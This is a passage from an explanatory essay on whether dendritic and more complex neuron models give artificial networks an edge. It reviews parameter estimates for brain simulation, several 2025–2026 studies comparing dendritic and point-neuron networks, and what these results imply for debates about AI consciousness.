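Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) concluded from the original result that simulating a brain at the biological level would take "staggeringly large computational resources". An exascale supercomputer, though, performs at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second, which in theory is enough for the Branch-ELM figure. But that figure leaves out the work of delivering each spike to thousands of other cells, and of simulating everything in a neuron that the surrogates don't copy.

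Neither total measures how much a brain learns, because neurons of the same type could share the parameters that describe the cell's fixed properties. In the Branch-ELM, about 4,500 parameters are weights on individual inputs and the other 3,500 or so describe the rest of the cell. If the cortex had 1,000 types of neuron (an invented number), sharing one set of 3,500 within each type would require 3.5 million parameters, instead of 5.6 × 10¹³ with a separate set for every neuron. Sharing would lose some accuracy, because real cells of the same type differ in shape, and it would save only storage, because the computer would still have to update every cell.

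The weights on individual inputs are different, because they stand for synapses that learning can change. For these weights, the smaller total is probably too low, because the simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, while a human pyramidal neuron may have 20,000 excitatory synapses or more. At 20,000 each, 16 billion neurons would have 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, more than all the parameters in the Branch-ELM estimate.

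These calculations also assume that a machine has to copy every neuron. Large language models don't copy any. They consist mostly of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, yet the October 2026 review *Local processors* says they have abilities people once thought unattainable. Many abilities evidently don't require neuron-like units, although ability alone doesn't settle whether a system is conscious.

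### Branches on a fixed budget

In 2025, Chavlis and Poirazi built artificial neurons with features of biological dendrites. FORTH's *Artificial Neural Networks with Dendrites* (2025), a press release from their research institute in Greece, reports that these networks recognized images accurately and robustly with significantly fewer parameters.

It is less clear that the dendrites' nonlinearity was responsible. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, point out that the 2025 study did not separate the effects of sparse connections. Poirazi is an author of both papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival camps. Wu and colleagues isolated the nonlinearity by using a simplified version of the two-layer neuron that Poirazi, Brannon and Mel tested in 2003:

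h = Σ_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

Each of the model neuron's K branches is an ordinary artificial unit with activation function σ, and the soma sends only the sum of their outputs, h, to the next layer.

To compare networks fairly, Wu and colleagues kept the number of weights and the amount of computation equal. A layer of D point neurons with D inputs has D² weights. A layer of D′ dendritic neurons with D′ inputs and K branches per neuron has K·D′² weights, so the two layers have the same number of weights when D′ = D/√K. For example, eight point neurons with eight inputs have 64 weights, as do four dendritic neurons with four inputs and four branches each.

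They then rebuilt ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with dendritic neurons and trained it to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. With the same number of weights, the dendritic networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, as long as they had at least a quarter as many neurons as the standard ResNet-18. The same was true after the team removed 85% of the connections, and further tests with Transformers and speech recognition gave similar results. Dendritic branches did not noticeably improve what a network could learn with a given number of weights.

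They did reduce the number of signals that had to travel between layers. This could save a lot of energy, because fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A brain might benefit similarly, since its long-range wiring takes up space and uses energy.

He, Du and Huang (2026) used much more realistic units in *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*, each a biophysical model with the shape of a mouse pyramidal neuron. The table compares the test accuracy of their networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10) with that of ordinary networks with the same layers, connections and training settings.

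| Task | Detailed neurons | Ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.42% | 98.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.63% | 52.95% |

The near-tie is unsurprising, because the dendrites were passive. He et al. show that, once the voltages settle, such a network performs almost the same weighted sums as an ordinary one. The result therefore provides little information about NMDA spikes or other active dendritic events. The detailed networks did better on images subtly altered to fool a different network. Under a strong attack of this kind, they scored 5.2 percentage points higher on MNIST and 3.6 points higher on CIFAR-10.

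The detailed network needed far more computation. Training it on CIFAR-10 took a week on one graphics processor, and He and colleagues estimated that a single pass through ImageNet would take a month. Simulating membranes is a very inefficient way to achieve accurate image recognition.

### How rich should a unit be?

In their comparison, Wu and colleagues varied the number of branches but kept each branch a simple unit without memory. Spieler and colleagues (2026) instead varied the complexity inside each unit, using networks of ELM neurons. They kept the total number of parameters fixed and divided it between adding neurons, making each neuron more complex and connecting the neurons to each other.

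One task was to add two spoken digits, which were converted into spikes on 700 channels. Another was to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. Adding neurons or making each neuron more complex improved performance. But when the total number of parameters was fixed, networks with very simple neurons or very few neurons did worse than those in between.

Spieler and colleagues explain this with a formula for how much useful information a layer carries:

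I = ½ Σ_{i=1}^{N} log₂(1 + s·i^(−β))

N is the number of neurons, and s is the strength of each neuron's useful signal relative to its errors. More internal parameters raise s, up to a limit. The exponent β describes how much the neurons' signals overlap. Because of this overlap, each added neuron contributes less than the one before.

A small example with invented values shows the trade-off. A layer has 1,200 parameters, and each neuron uses 10 of them for connections. The value of β is 1, and s is a tenth of the number of internal parameters in each neuron.

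| Neurons | Internal parameters per neuron | s | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 110 | 11 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 590 | 59 | 5.4 |

A hundred crude neurons carry little information because each one is so inaccurate, and two elaborate neurons are too few. With four times the budget, the best split in this example is about 20 neurons with 230 internal parameters each, so there are more neurons and each is more complex. The same happened in the Wikipedia networks when Spieler and colleagues quadrupled the layer's budget. The best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

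This is good evidence against assuming that the simplest unit is always the most efficient. An intermediate design also did best when the team fixed the number of operations or the running time instead of the number of parameters. But the main experiments compared ELM networks only with one another, and even the simplest of these had neurons with internal memory, so the results don't show that an ELM network would beat a language model made of standard units. In their earlier paper, Spieler and colleagues compared the ELM neuron with older standard designs. The ELM neuron scored over 70% on Pathfinder-X, a visual task that presents an image as a sequence of about 16,000 steps, whereas many Transformer-based models learned nothing.

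### When richer units help

Extra complexity inside a unit can make up for poorly organised inputs. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) gave each ELM neuron either a group of related inputs or the same number of inputs chosen at random. A related group was a band of neighbouring sound frequencies for spoken digits, and a single direction of motion for hand gestures.

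Networks wired with related inputs were more accurate than randomly wired ones at every size the team tested, so adding neurons did not remove the disadvantage of random wiring. With enough memory units inside each neuron, however, the two kinds of wiring performed equally well on spoken digits, and the difference became much smaller on gestures. The networks being compared had equal numbers of parameters, but neurons with more memory units had more parameters each. The study therefore shows that neurons with more memory units can compensate for random wiring, but not that they are the most efficient way to do so.

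*Avoiding Catastrophe* goes further and argues that in some settings extra simple units cannot replace dendrites. In its experiments, networks learned several tasks by trial and error. A network with dendrites and sparse activity far outperformed an ordinary three-layer network with 500,000 more parameters. According to the paper, what the ordinary network learned for one task interfered with the others, and a larger ordinary network had the same problem.

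That is an advantage in training, but simple units might still carry out the same computation with weights that training didn't find. The design also combined dendrites with sparse activity, so dendrites may account for only part of the advantage.

The most detailed comparison so far has mixed results. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, trained networks whose neurons had up to 120 dendritic compartments. In one version, inhibition is subtracted from excitation, as in a standard artificial unit. In the other, called shunting, it acts as a divisor. For a branch tip with excitation E and inhibition I, the shunting rule is

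u = E / (1 + E + I)

If E is 3, raising I from 0 to 4 halves u, from 0.75 to 0.375. Subtracting I from E would instead take the result from 3 to −1.

On CIFAR-10, small groups of branched neurons were more accurate than point neurons with the same number of active connections. With 1,200 connections per neuron, most of this advantage had disappeared by 64 neurons, but with 6,000 connections it remained at that size. Point neurons did better on test images with strong random noise, probably because each one averages over many more inputs before its nonlinear step. Spreading 6,000 connections over two large compartments instead of 120 small ones raised the shunting network's accuracy under noise by 13.9 percentage points.

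Safaai and colleagues compared four dendritic tree shapes, from one level of branches to four, with the same numbers of neurons, compartments, connections and trainable parameters. On clean images, accuracy fell slightly with depth with shunting inhibition and more with subtractive inhibition. This suggests that a neuron with more layers of branches doesn't necessarily learn better, but the units had no spikes or timing, so the test leaves out much of what dendrites do.

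Networks with the same number of active connections can also differ greatly in how many parameters they train. In one set of 64-neuron networks, the branched version chose its connections from a large bank of candidates and trained about 47 million parameters, while the point-neuron version trained about 396,000.

The same issue affects the largest test, in which dendritic neurons replaced two layers of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. With about 1.4 million parameters left after training, the shunting version was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than a sparse network of ordinary units. But it used a larger bank of candidates during training, and ordinary layers that the team pruned and retrained reached similar accuracy. None of the replacements matched the original AlexNet.

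### What digital hardware can and can't supply

Whether a unit counts as rich or simple depends partly on where we draw its boundary. A four-branch neuron in the study by Wu and colleagues is four ordinary units whose outputs a computer adds together, and an ELM neuron is a small network with memory. Both run on the same graphics processors as other AI models, so digital hardware doesn't restrict engineers to point neurons. Engineers use simple units because they are easy to train and run fast on existing chips, and could switch if another design worked better.

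This supports the view that artificial units are cruder than neurons but not different in kind, at least in how they turn inputs into outputs. It doesn't affect the claim that consciousness depends on a physical mechanism, because an ELM neuron's memory units are only stored numbers. A functionalist wouldn't object to the hardware but would still need to know which computations produce experience, and none of these experiments tested that.
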